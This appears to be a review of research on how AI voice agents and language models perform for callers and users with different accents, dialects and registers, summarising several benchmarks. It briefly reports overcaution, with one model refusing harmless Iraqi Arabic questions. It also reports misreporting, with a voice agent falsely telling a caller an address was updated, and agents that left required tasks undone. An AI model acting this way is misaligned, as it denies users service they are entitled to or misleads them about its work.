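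Asking the caller helps only if the agent understands the reply, and a caller whose accent caused the first error will answer in the same accent. Spelling the word out may help, but it takes time. In the tests of *τ-Elicitation* (2026), mispronounced words lowered the success rate by only half a percentage point, but agents asked for spellings 24 percentage points more often and calls took 26 seconds longer. Two groups of callers could therefore have the same success rate even though one has to work harder. On tasks with several values, automatically checking each value and asking again when the check failed raised the success rate from 64% to 82%.

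Reading a code back to the caller can introduce new errors. Bogavelli and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 repeatedly pronounced the facility code "IXC" as "IXP". A caller who hears the wrong code can't tell whether the agent misheard it or only misspoke.

### How much success falls when callers speak

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three audio-native voice agents, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, all released between December 2025 and February 2026. The agents handled 278 customer-service tasks that already existed in written form: 114 in retail, 114 in telecoms and 50 for an airline. A language model played the caller, and software turned its words into synthetic speech. To pass a task, an agent had to leave the company's database in the correct final state and give the caller the information the task required.

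Working in text, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. The voice agents completed 31% to 51% in clean conditions (American voices and no background noise) and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions (varied accents, noise, interruptions and a poor line). So most of the gap with GPT-5 was present even in clean conditions. Some of it probably reflects weaker reasoning, since GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers and a voice agent has to reply within a second or two. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, completed only 54%, three percentage points more than the best voice agent in clean conditions.

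Ray and colleagues also examined 91 failed calls on tasks that systems could complete in easier conditions, and identified the first serious error in each. The agent misheard something in 26 calls, reasoned badly in 29, and made something up in 12, such as telling a caller that it had updated an address when it hadn't. The simulated caller was at fault in 14, and the agent stopped responding or ran out of time in the other 10.

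Mishearing did the most damage at the start of a call, when the agent had to confirm the caller's identity before it could do anything else. Agents often got names and email addresses wrong even after callers spelled them out. In one call about a jigsaw puzzle, the agent said it had tried an email address that the caller had never given. It found her account only after she spelled out her name and gave her postcode.

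These scores are already out of date. *τ-voice*, an update from Sierra, which developed the benchmark, reports that a newer xAI agent completed 67% of the tasks in April 2026. The same model scored 52.1% in a separate run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, so the result depends heavily on the set-up. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena LeaderBoard*, which uses a different test, lists success rates of 94.7% for a later xAI agent and 90.5% for a cascade from ElevenLabs. That test evidently has easier tasks or more lenient scoring, because GPT-Realtime-1.5 scores 85.1% on it but scored 35% in the realistic conditions of τ-Voice. None of these overall scores shows whether callers with different accents now get equal service.

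### Is accent to blame?

Ray and colleagues repeated the retail tasks with one difficulty at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| Noise and a poor line | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
| Varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| Interruptions and asides | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| All three | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

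Accents lowered scores the most on average, but mainly because xAI's agent lost 18 points, or 38% of its clean score. Google's lost one point. For both Google and OpenAI, interruptions and asides lowered scores more than accents did. Oddly, xAI's agent did better with all three difficulties than with accents alone. Ray and colleagues suggest that the other difficulties partly compensated, but chance may explain some of it, since each condition has only 114 tasks and both the agents and the simulated callers vary from run to run.

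Bogavelli and colleagues object that τ-Voice changed the caller's persona along with the accent. The two callers in the clean condition are a calm man from the Midwest and an irritated suburban woman. The five in the accent condition include a Bengali man who speaks slowly and sounds far away, a hurried Senegalese man with a French accent, and a woman in her eighties whose description mentions no accent. So pace, mood, age and sound quality vary along with accent. The objection is fair. But the personas probably changed how callers sounded more than what they said, because the descriptions went to the speech software and every caller had the same instruction to be brief. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) also includes accents without isolating their effect.

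EVA-Bench tests the effects of accent and noise separately. It has 213 scenarios in airline service, healthcare staffing and IT support, and its callers are also synthetic. The software offers French, Indian, Spanish and Chinese accents, but Bogavelli and colleagues tested only the French one, on 90 of the scenarios with three attempts at each. They ran the same 90 scenarios with coffee-shop noise, and again with the accent and noise together. Of the 12 systems, seven are cascades and five are audio-native. Two of those five are hybrids, which take in sound directly but use a separate program to speak. The table shows the tasks completed in clean conditions across all 213 scenarios, and the change in percentage points on the 90 scenarios.

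| System | Design | Clean (%) | French accent | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe + Gemini 3 Flash | Cascade | 73.6 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| Parakeet + Gemma 4 31B | Cascade | 63.7 | −3.3 | −5.9 | −6.2 |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4 | Cascade | 60.9 | −14.4* | −19.9* | −31.4* |
| Nova-3 + GPT-5.4-mini | Cascade | 46.5 | −12.1* | −18.7* | −31.3* |
| Whisper + Qwen3.5 27B | Cascade | 41.7 | −12.8* | −19.5* | −22.8* |
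| Ink-Whisper + Haiku 4.5 | Cascade | 37.4 | −10.9* | +0.2 | −18.3* |
| Cohere + Gemma 4 26B | Cascade | 33.8 | −17.6* | −7.2* | −14.6* |
| Gemini 3 Flash + separate voice | Hybrid | 67.4 | −15.2* | −0.4 | −10.4* |
| Ultravox | Hybrid | 47.3 | −1.9 | −0.4 | −9.0* |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | Speech to speech | 73.9 | +4.1 | −5.5 | −9.2* |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Speech to speech | 47.3 | −0.7 | −3.3 | −2.2 |
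| GPT-Realtime-mini | Speech to speech | 34.5 | −3.9 | −4.3 | −3.2 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The French accent lowered the cascades' scores by 10 points on average, about as much as the noise did, and had no significant effect on the three speech-to-speech systems. But design alone doesn't explain the results, because the accent barely lowered two cascades' scores and lowered one hybrid's by 15 points. GPT-Realtime-mini's score also fell little, but it failed about two thirds of tasks with or without the accent.

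The cascade with Scribe, ElevenLabs' recogniser, was the most robust and transcribed names and codes almost perfectly. ElevenLabs also made the callers' voices, so Scribe may have had an advantage it would not have with real callers.

Some of the cascades' losses may come from the agent failing to respond rather than from mishearing. The five that did significantly worse with the accent were also the five that often went silent after the caller gave a short reply such as "Yes, that's correct", even in clean calls. Their timing got worse with the French voice.

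The French accent also came with a different voice, because the speech software didn't offer one voice in several accents. Bogavelli and colleagues acknowledge that the voice may have caused some of the effect. Their test improves on τ-Voice by keeping the caller's behaviour constant, but results from one synthetic French speaker are weak evidence of how Indian or Chinese callers would fare.

### Hearing and understanding

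Even a perfect transcript won't be enough if a caller uses dialect words that the language model doesn't know. In the Tsugaru dialect of northern Japan, for example, the word for "annoying" is "taigi", while in standard Japanese it is "mendokusai". *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) separated this problem from mishearing by giving models the same dialect sentences as text and as audio.

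They took four fairly small language models and made two versions of each, one that reads and one that listens through the sound-processing part of Whisper. Both versions translated sentences from 20 dialects into English. Translation requires a model to work out what a sentence means, whereas a chat model could reply "Was it good?" to a sentence about food without knowing what the speaker had eaten. Mizumoto and colleagues then calculated

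robustness = score on dialect / score on standard Japanese

so that 1 means the dialect made no difference. The main score, BLEU, measures how closely the wording of a translation matches a reference.

Averaged over the four models and two sets of sentences, robustness was 0.81 for text and 0.73 for speech, meaning that dialect lowered the score by 19% when the models read the sentences and by 27% when they heard them. About 70% of the loss with speech therefore also occurred with text. A second score, which compares meaning, fell less, by 7% for text and 9% for speech. Dialects that were hard to read were usually also hard to hear (the correlation on BLEU was 0.85).

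The split between hearing and understanding is only approximate. The dialect recordings were of real people, but the corpus had no standard Japanese recordings, so Mizumoto and colleagues used a synthetic voice for those sentences. They think this voice explains why the listening models scored better on some dialects than on standard Japanese. If the synthetic speech was hard to follow, the comparison understates how much the models lost through mishearing. Retraining the sound-processing part on dialect speech improved robustness for most dialects, especially Tsugaru, so mishearing was clearly part of the problem. But Tsugaru was also among the hardest dialects for text-only models.

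## Do language models understand written dialect as well as the standard form?

Typed text doesn't pass through a speech recogniser, so if a language model does worse on a written dialect, the cause is either the model or the test. Reported gaps range from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points, and much of that variation comes from how researchers chose the questions and counted the answers.

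### Reasoning problems in African American English

In late 2024, Lin and colleagues tested 13 models on ReDial, their 1,216 pairs of problems in programming, logic, arithmetic and planning. With no special instructions, the models solved an average of 59.7% of the problems in standard English and 52.9% in African American English. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest gap, falling from 83.2% to 71.6%. The company's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell only from 89.2% to 86.6%.

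Most of GPT-4o's loss came from the 240 planning problems, which list the steps of a job and ask how quickly somebody could finish it when some steps can run at the same time. GPT-4o solved 78% of them in standard English and 31% in dialect, which accounts for about 9 of the 11.6 points. It lost about 3 points on the other 976 problems. When Lin and colleagues told it to think step by step, its planning score in dialect rose to 66%. That instruction doesn't explain the dialect, so GPT-4o must have been able to understand many of the problems it had failed. Perhaps the dialect wording made it less likely to write out its working.

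In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated the test on newer models, once letting them reason step by step and once telling them not to. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the four kinds of problem, and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Standard, with reasoning | Dialect, with reasoning | Gap | Standard, no reasoning | Dialect, no reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
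| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | −3.1 | 63.3 | 59.6 | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | −3.4 | 57.2 | 53.2 | −4.0 |
| Qwen 3, larger | 92.3 | 87.9 | −4.4 | 50.3 | 47.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 | −1.5 | 38.1 | 35.7 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | −4.4 | 54.0 | 51.0 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | −5.7 | 41.5 | 36.2 | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | −1.6 | 51.2 | 49.2 | −2.1 |
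| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9 | 59.7 | −4.2 | 49.6 | 46.4 | −3.3 |

Every model did worse on African American English in both conditions. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 8.9% to 12.0%, a gap of 3.1 points, or about 37 extra wrong answers in 1,200. A speaker of the dialect would therefore see about a third more mistakes.

Reasoning narrowed the gap for four models and widened it for the other four. It helped most in arithmetic, where GPT-5.5 lost 7 points without reasoning and 2 points with it.

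The two rounds aren't strictly comparable. Yang rebuilt the test from its original sources, repaired corrupted questions, removed duplicates and turned the problems into multiple choice. Some of the repairs, such as fixing grammar and capital letters, may have helped the standard versions more than the dialect ones. Even so, the gap shows no sign of closing. GPT-5.5 lost about as much in 2026 as o1 did in 2024, and about as much as GPT-4o did outside the planning problems.

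### Dialect or looser wording?

A gap of about three points could still have more than one cause. Some of the errors Lin and colleagues describe are failures to understand the dialect. GPT-4o treated "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement, when it was an instruction to give the function that name. In Austin's terms, this is an error about the sentence's force rather than its content.

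Other rewrites may have been less exact. One speaker rewrote "encode the answer" as "wrap it up", which is natural but drops a technical term. Lin and colleagues found that phrases of this kind predicted GPT-4o's losses somewhat better (a correlation of −0.32) than the dialect features in linguists' lists (−0.26). However, the standard versions are exam prose and the rewrites are conversational, so the pairs differ in register as well as dialect.

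Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, criticise an earlier set of paired tweets. The paid workers who turned tweets in African American English into standard English also made them more formal and removed swear words, although they had been told to keep most of the swearing. In more than 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swearing than the standard English version. A model that reacts differently to the two versions may be reacting to the swearing.

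Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the ReDial gap. Lin and colleagues added typing errors to the standard problems until the text was as hard for three models to predict as the dialect. The two larger models still scored higher on the misspelled text than on the dialect. Yang similarly reports that misspelling or translating the problems lowered nine smaller models' scores by at most 1.2 points, while the dialect lowered them by 3.1. Neither comparison rules out looser wording as a cause. Casual rewrites in standard English by the same 13 people could test that.

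### A drop that appears without any dialect effect

Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, report much larger losses. They used Multi-VALUE, the program that applies documented grammatical rules, to rewrite questions from three standard tests in six varieties of English, and left the answers and any supporting text unchanged. The tests were BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google; SciQ, which has science exam questions; and MMLU, which has four-option questions on 57 subjects.

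Pan and colleagues' main results cover only questions that a model had first answered correctly in standard English. For these questions, accuracy on BoolQ and MMLU fell by roughly 5 to 20 points in African American English and Singaporean English. They chose this measure because it isolates questions a model can evidently answer in one variety but not in another. They regard questions that a model fails in both as less informative.

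A model can answer a question correctly by luck, so counting only the questions it first got right can show a drop in accuracy that didn't happen. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 40. It gets about 10 of those right and scores 70. If somebody rewords all 100 questions in a way that doesn't affect which ones it can reliably answer but makes it guess again on the rest, it still scores about 70. But of the 70 questions it first got right, it now gets the 60 it can reliably answer and about a quarter of the 10 lucky ones, which makes 62.5, or 89%. Accuracy seems to have dropped by 11 points because the measure leaves out the 30 questions the model first got wrong, where it gains about 7.5 lucky answers.

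In general, if a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses correctly with probability *g* on the rest, then

share right again = (*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*²) / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*g*)

The false drop is larger for a model that guesses more often. In practice a small change of wording won't alter every guess, so the formula gives an upper limit on the false drop that guessing alone can cause.

Pan and colleagues also report results for all the altered questions, so readers can see how much the selection matters. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

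| Model and test | African American English, all questions | African American English, first answered correctly | Singaporean English, all questions | Singaporean English, first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, BoolQ | −3.6 | −14.1 | −4.8 | −16.7 |
| Gemma 2B, MMLU | +0.1 | −15.6 | 0.0 | −21.6 |
| Mistral 7B, BoolQ | −2.8 | −8.1 | −5.6 | −11.8 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | −1.8 | −7.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 |
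| GPT-4o-mini, BoolQ | −1.9 | −5.0 | −3.1 | −7.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | −2.3 | −7.7 | −2.8 | −11.2 |

The two measures differ most clearly for Gemma 2B, which scores 34% on MMLU in standard English, where guessing alone would give 25%. Singaporean English seems to lower its score by 21.6 points on the questions it had first got right, but doesn't lower its score on the whole test. The two measures nearly agree on SciQ, where all three models score above 94% and have little need to guess. In African American English, GPT-4o-mini lost 0.7 points on all the SciQ questions and 1.2 on those it had first got right.

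The figures for all questions have a smaller flaw. They compare accuracy on the questions that the rules altered with accuracy on every question in standard English. For most dialects the two sets are nearly the same, but the rules for Chicano English altered only 6,772 of 11,672 MMLU questions, and those seem to have been harder already. GPT-4o-mini appears to lose 6.1 points on them, but it kept 95.2% of its correct answers, so its true loss can't be more than about 3.3 points.

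Pan and colleagues then applied grammatical rules one at a time to find out which lowered accuracy most. Three stood out: using "it" for "there", as in "it's a problem with the car"; leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun; and using "y'all" for "you". Each accounted for at least 45% of the full dialect's effect on the questions where it applied. It seems unlikely that "y'all" confuses a model trained on much of the internet, and part of the effect may come from guessing. The test again used only questions that the model had first answered correctly, some perhaps by luck, so an edit could lower the score but never raise it. Guessing doesn't explain the whole effect, because some edits did more harm than others. Dropping "the" rarely lowered accuracy, while moving a phrase to the front of the sentence lowered it in all three models.

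Some of the remaining loss may come from the conversion program, Multi-VALUE. Oh and colleagues show that it turns "a good sign that locals eat there regularly" into "a good sign that eats there regularly", which leaves out who eats there. But Lin and colleagues found that models lose less on text converted by rules than on human rewrites, so these tests may also understate the loss that speakers experience. GPT-4o-mini lost between 0.7 and 2.3 points in African American English across all questions, slightly less than the gaps in ReDial.

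Losses are larger when a language model writes the dialect. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, had a model rewrite MMLU questions using 11 features of African American English. GPT-4 Turbo's score on social science fell from 85.3% to 71.1%. Speakers of the dialect rated a sample of the rewrites 8 out of 10 for realism. But when the researchers converted questions back to standard English, only 93.7% still meant the same, so changed meanings could explain several points of the loss. GPT-4 Turbo lost only 1.8 points on logic puzzles, which need careful reading. If the dialect's grammar were the main obstacle, the loss on the puzzles would probably have been at least as large.

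Zhou and colleagues also found that the models explained their answers in simpler language when questions were in African American English, often at the level of the last year of high school instead of college. Accuracy scores would not reflect this difference, which a user might welcome or find condescending.

### What the gap in Iraqi Arabic measures

Alseelawi and Aljumaily tested 27 models, including newer systems, on Mizan, a benchmark they published in September 2026. They report that most scored 14 to 18 points lower on Iraqi Arabic than on Modern Standard Arabic. GPT-6 Astra, which they tested three days after its release, scored 100 in Modern Standard Arabic and 84.4 in Iraqi Arabic. They conclude that every current system has a dialect gap.

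Only the Iraqi score includes the document-reading task, in which a model extracts six details, such as the reference number and the action required, from a simulated official letter. The other two parts, on understanding the language and on general knowledge, are multiple choice in both varieties. No model scored above 56.4 on the letters, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7. Its overall Iraqi score of 84.4 is the average of the three parts, so it must have averaged nearly 100 on the other two, answering almost all of the 100 Iraqi multiple-choice questions correctly.

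By the same arithmetic, all eight of the top-ranked models must have averaged about 95% or more on the multiple-choice parts, even if each had matched the best result on the letters. A model with perfect multiple-choice answers and the best letter score would still reach only 85.5 overall. That also explains why the gap varies so little between models. ALLaM-7B, a small model built by Saudi Arabia's data authority, has a gap of 15.3 points, and GPT-6 Astra has a gap of 15.6.

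The errors on the letters have little to do with dialect vocabulary. Models copied the whole letterhead, although Iraqi practice is to name only the issuing office. They paraphrased the required action when the scoring required the exact wording, and they invented values for details missing from the letter. These errors matter to a government office that wants to use the models, but showing that dialect caused any of them would require testing the models on a standard Arabic version of the task.

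One leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did have trouble with the Iraqi questions themselves. It scored 77.3, largely because it refused several harmless questions about everyday words. Those refusals were a failure of safety measures rather than comprehension.

A model could score almost perfectly on Mizan's 50 four-option language questions and still misunderstand some of what an Iraqi might type. The questions cover common words such as "hassa" ("now"), usually in a sentence. They are too easy to separate the best models, so they could miss a gap of a few points like the one in ReDial. Mizan also includes 150 tasks in which models write Iraqi Arabic, translate it or respond to sensitive requests, but human judges had not yet scored these.

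### Small models and small dialects

Small models make more real mistakes in Iraqi Arabic. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 61.2 on the Iraqi parts. Given the range of scores on the letters, it must have answered between 64% and 76% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Alseelawi and Aljumaily found that small models confused Iraqi words with similar-looking standard ones and made factual errors about institutions created since 2003. But Llama 3.1 8B also missed 20% of the standard Arabic questions, so part of its problem is that its Arabic is weak in general.

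Alseelawi and Aljumaily also argue that models built for Arabic are really built for the standard variety. They say that two such models, ALLaM-7B and SILMA-9B, matched Mistral's general-purpose Ministral 8B on standard Arabic but scored about 10 points lower on Iraqi. In their own results, however, the Arabic models also trailed by 10 points on standard Arabic, scoring 80 to Ministral's 90. The Arabic models may be weaker overall, and the researchers also ran them in a compressed form that can lower accuracy.

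Models do much worse on a dialect with far fewer speakers and little written text. Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026), in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, tested 12 openly available models on the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. They scanned a 1966 dictionary, extracted 2,351 words with their meanings, and asked the models to define 1,851 of them in Standard German. Another model judged whether each definition matched the dictionary's. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, got 6.3% right, and the average was 4.2%. The same models averaged 86.9% when defining English words.

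Models did even worse when given a meaning and asked for the Mainz word. The best one succeeded 1.5% of the time. Putting 50 similarly spelled words and their meanings in the prompt raised the score for definitions from 6.3% to only 9.2%.

These models lack much of the dialect vocabulary. "Schimmes", for example, means "hunger" and looks nothing like the standard word. A manual check of 50 definitions that the automatic judge had rejected found that all 50 were wrong, so overly strict judging doesn't explain the result. If anything, the judge accepted slightly too many definitions.

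How much this matters to a user is less clear. The dictionary gives words without the context that a request supplies. Someone who asks for a glass of "Bitzelwasser" (sparkling water) has already said that it is a drink, and the word contains "Wasser", German for water. A dialect dictionary also concentrates on words that differ from the standard, while most words in an ordinary dialect sentence are close to it. Bui and colleagues say that the dialect has been losing its distinctive words for decades, so some present-day speakers might fail parts of the test too. There is no human score for comparison, and the researchers did not test leading commercial models.

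The contrast with Mizan therefore comes partly from the dialects and partly from the tests. Iraqi Arabic has tens of millions of speakers, and Mizan excluded rare words and offered four possible answers. Bui and colleagues used whatever words the dictionary contained and offered no answer choices. Random guessing would score 25% on the first test and close to zero on the second. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's grasp of a dialect depends heavily on the dialect and the model, so a good result for a large dialect is little evidence of how well a model understands a small one.

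### Must a model be able to name the dialect?

Oh and colleagues offer a different explanation for failures on dialect, arguing that a model has to recognise a user's dialect before it can reliably understand the request. They gave 17 models conversations in nine national varieties of English and asked them to pick the variety from a list. The best model identified only about 70% correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English 33% of the time and called it American almost as often. Irish, Scottish and Indian English were often mistaken for British English.

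Dialect does matter for the British shopper who orders red pants, because nothing else in the order shows whether the shopper means underwear or trousers. But few words are ambiguous in this way. A model that mistakes a Canadian for an American will usually still understand the request, because the two varieties look so alike. When a word is ambiguous, the delivery address may make the meaning clear, or the agent can ask what the user means without needing to know the user's dialect.

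The experiments also don't test the claim directly, because they didn't measure whether a model that got the name wrong also misunderstood what the user wanted. Oh and colleagues measured whether models could name the variety and whether they could choose the reply written in it. When they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to choose suitable replies, it became 16 to 20 points better at naming varieties in short conversations. But training models to name varieties made them about 11 points worse, on average, at choosing replies. If choosing a suitable reply depended on naming the variety first, training in naming should have helped. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to look for a few telltale words. If so, a model can get good at naming a dialect without getting better at serving its speakers.

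Yang could tell from the internal activity of nine small models, with over 99% accuracy, whether a problem was in standard or African American English. Such models still do worse on the dialect, so having information about which dialect was used did not prevent the errors.

Knowing the variety is more clearly useful for writing the reply, where a model has to choose between "colour" and "color". But the linguists who worked with Oh and colleagues said that models should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's documented grammatical features, and native speakers mostly preferred replies without them.

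### Amazon's shopping assistant

All of these studies put test questions to models, but Harvey and colleagues audited a product, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, which has been available to all the company's American customers since September 2024. They collected questions that Amazon had suggested to shoppers or said that shoppers were asking, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. They used Multi-VALUE to convert each question into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made the questions progressively messier by removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. They entered all 720 versions by hand in Amazon's app, using the product's page when a question was about a particular item, and cleared the chat history each time.

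Rufus gave worse answers to the dialect versions, and typing errors widened the gap. When asked on a jacket's page "is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus gave the fabric and washing instructions. When asked the same question in African American English, "this here jacket machine washable?", it gave links to other jackets. Rufus apparently recognized the word "jacket" but treated a question about one product as a search for more. The shopper can easily ask again, but can't tell from the reply that the wording was the problem.

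The audit has the advantage of testing the whole product that customers use. Rufus combines a language model that Amazon built for it with a system that looks up products, reviews and customers' questions. Either part could have caused the error in the jacket example, and an outsider with only the app can't tell which did. This combination may be why Rufus had trouble with a question that a leading model would probably find easy. It also means that good scores for a model don't guarantee good service from a product built around it.

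A program, Multi-VALUE, generated the dialect questions, and nobody had checked its Singaporean English with native speakers. People shopping on a phone may use fewer dialect features than Multi-VALUE inserts, but they also leave out capitals and make typing errors, which ReDial and the question-answering tests mostly exclude. If the effects of dialect and messy typing add up in other systems as they did in Rufus, tests on clean text understate the problems dialect speakers have.

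## Does the register of a request matter as much as its dialect?

A user who types "I was wondering whether you could forward this to Carlos" instead of "forward this to Carlos" changes the register but not the dialect. Chen and colleagues varied both on the same email tasks, so their results allow a direct comparison. Indirect requests lowered success on every test. Formal requests lowered success more than casual ones did, and on tasks that required action, they lowered it about as much as the hardest dialect did, or more.

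### Three tests of an email assistant

*EnronQA* (Ryan, 2025) tests whether an assistant can find information. It contains 103,638 emails from 150 inboxes at Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and questions that the emails answer. Chen and colleagues used 400 of the questions. For each one, a search program picked five emails from the right person's inbox, and a language model used them to write a one-sentence answer.

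ToolTalk and WorkBench test whether an agent does what the user asks. In ToolTalk (Farn and Shin, 2023), a user makes requests over several turns and the agent carries them out with 28 simulated tools. An agent passes a conversation only if it makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. Chen and colleagues used the 50 hardest conversations. WorkBench (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office with email, a calendar and customer records. An agent passes a task if the databases end up in exactly the right state, regardless of the steps it took. Chen and colleagues used the 90 email tasks.

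WorkBench is no longer hard for the best agents. In 2024, the best agent completed 43% of its tasks. Styles and Miller (2026) report in *WorkBench Revisited* that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% by June 2026, though corrections to the benchmark account for some of the rise. Both scores are for the original wording, which is mostly terse commands.

Chen and colleagues mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, but also ran the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on EnronQA and ToolTalk. They used rules to produce the dialect versions of requests, and every rewritten request had to pass checks that its meaning was intact.

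### What each wording cost

The table gives GPT-5.6 Terra's score on the original wording and the change in percentage points for each rewrite. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (% correct) | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
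| Long and rambling | −3.0* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Stressed or angry | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5* |
| Second-language mistakes | −1.8 | −9.3* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

The sizes can be compared within a column but not across columns, because each benchmark defines success differently. A ToolTalk conversation has about four user turns, and one mistake fails the whole conversation. Over four turns, an 11-point drop in per-turn accuracy, from 85% to 74%, lowers the share of conversations passed by 22 points, from 52% to 30%.

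Rewriting in itself did little harm. Of the 12 results for the plain rewrites, which have no marked style, only one was significant, a 9-point drop on ToolTalk when the requests were shortened. The plain rewrites also suggest that GPT-5.6 Terra had not simply memorised WorkBench's original sentences, because any rewording should then have hurt its score, and these rewrites lowered it by at most 2.6 points. Memorisation was a concern because WorkBench has been public since 2024, and Styles and Miller warn that newer models may have seen its tasks in training.

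Dialect lowered scores on EnronQA by similar amounts for all four varieties, but its effect on the agents was uneven. Indian English lowered scores by 14.7 points on ToolTalk and 1.9 on WorkBench. Black South African English did not lower GPT-5.6 Terra's score on ToolTalk, but GPT-5.4-mini lost 18 points on the same sentences, so the difficulty depends on the model as much as the dialect. Second-language mistakes lowered agent scores more than dialect did. The mistakes lowered them by 9.3 points on ToolTalk and 4.1 on WorkBench, while the dialects lowered them by an average of 7.6 and 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that dialect hurts more than scattered mistakes do, but they base this on EnronQA, where the four dialects lowered scores by 3.0 points on average and the mistakes by 1.8.

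The dialect sentences are a deliberate worst case, while the indirect and formal rewrites are closer to what people type every day. Register may therefore matter more than dialect grammar for ordinary users of these agents, but testing this would require realistic dialect text.

### How firm are the results?

Chen and colleagues made 42 comparisons with GPT-5.6 Terra, counting the plain rewrites, and didn't correct for their number. If wording had no effect, about two would look significant by chance, but sixteen did. A strict correction (Bonferroni) requires a p-value below about 0.0012. The indirect and formal losses on ToolTalk meet that threshold, but the WorkBench losses, at 0.002 and 0.003, do not. A more lenient correction (Benjamini–Hochberg), which limits the expected share of false positives among the findings, keeps at least seven results, including indirect wording on all three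 benchmarks, formal wording on both agent benchmarks, and Indian English on EnronQA and ToolTalk. The main pattern survives, but the results marked significant for Singapore English and angry wording on WorkBench are less trustworthy.

The indirect result on WorkBench is also hard to interpret because it covers all 90 tasks, although only 64 of the 90 indirect rewrites passed the checks. The others failed mostly because, in only hinting at the action, they also lost the detail that identified which record to change. If the results include these rejected rewrites, some of the 10.7-point loss comes from requests that no agent could have carried out. If the original wording was used for those tasks instead, the loss on truly indirect requests would be nearer 15 points.

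GPT-5.6 Terra was the strongest of the three models on the original wording, but it also had the highest number of significant losses. Across EnronQA and ToolTalk, 11 of its 20 results for marked styles and dialects were significant, compared with eight for GPT-5.4-mini and one for Kimi K2.6. Its losses were also larger, partly because its scores on the original wording were higher. Chen and colleagues conclude that choosing a stronger model does not replace testing. That's fair, but a user who writes indirectly would still do best with GPT-5.6 Terra. On ToolTalk it completed about 30% of the indirect conversations, compared with 25% for Kimi K2.6 and 18% for GPT-5.4-mini.

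Indirect wording significantly lowered all three models' performance on ToolTalk, while formal wording did so only for the two from OpenAI. The effect of formal wording may therefore be limited to OpenAI's models.

### Work left undone

On ToolTalk, GPT-5.6 Terra did less of what was required when requests were worded indirectly or formally. The share of required tool calls it made fell by 11.3 points with indirect wording and 10.3 points with formal wording. The share of its calls that were incorrect did not change significantly with either.

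Formal wording had a starker effect on WorkBench. The share of tasks in which the agent made no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%, which accounts for nearly all of the loss in accuracy. Unwanted changes to the databases fell from 8.9% of tasks to 4.8%. A company that monitored its agent only for harmful actions would therefore have seen an improvement and missed the tasks the agent had stopped doing.

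When requests were worded indirectly, the agent still made at least one call in 98.5% of tasks. Chen and colleagues infer that it made the wrong calls, because its score for overlap with the expected calls fell by 8.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. But casual wording lowered the same score by 14.8 points and hardly affected accuracy. An agent can evidently make different calls from those expected and still complete the task, so the overlap score is weak evidence of what went wrong with indirect requests.

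### What happens to the main verb

Suppose a user wants an assistant to forward an email. The plain command is "Forward Sarah's last email about the budget to Carlos", and its main verb names the action. A formal version might be "I wanted to check whether you would be able to forward Sarah's last email about the budget to Carlos." Here the main verb is "wanted", and "forward" is in a subordinate clause. An indirect version might be "Carlos still doesn't have Sarah's last email about the budget." The word "forward" doesn't appear, so the assistant has to work out the action from the situation.

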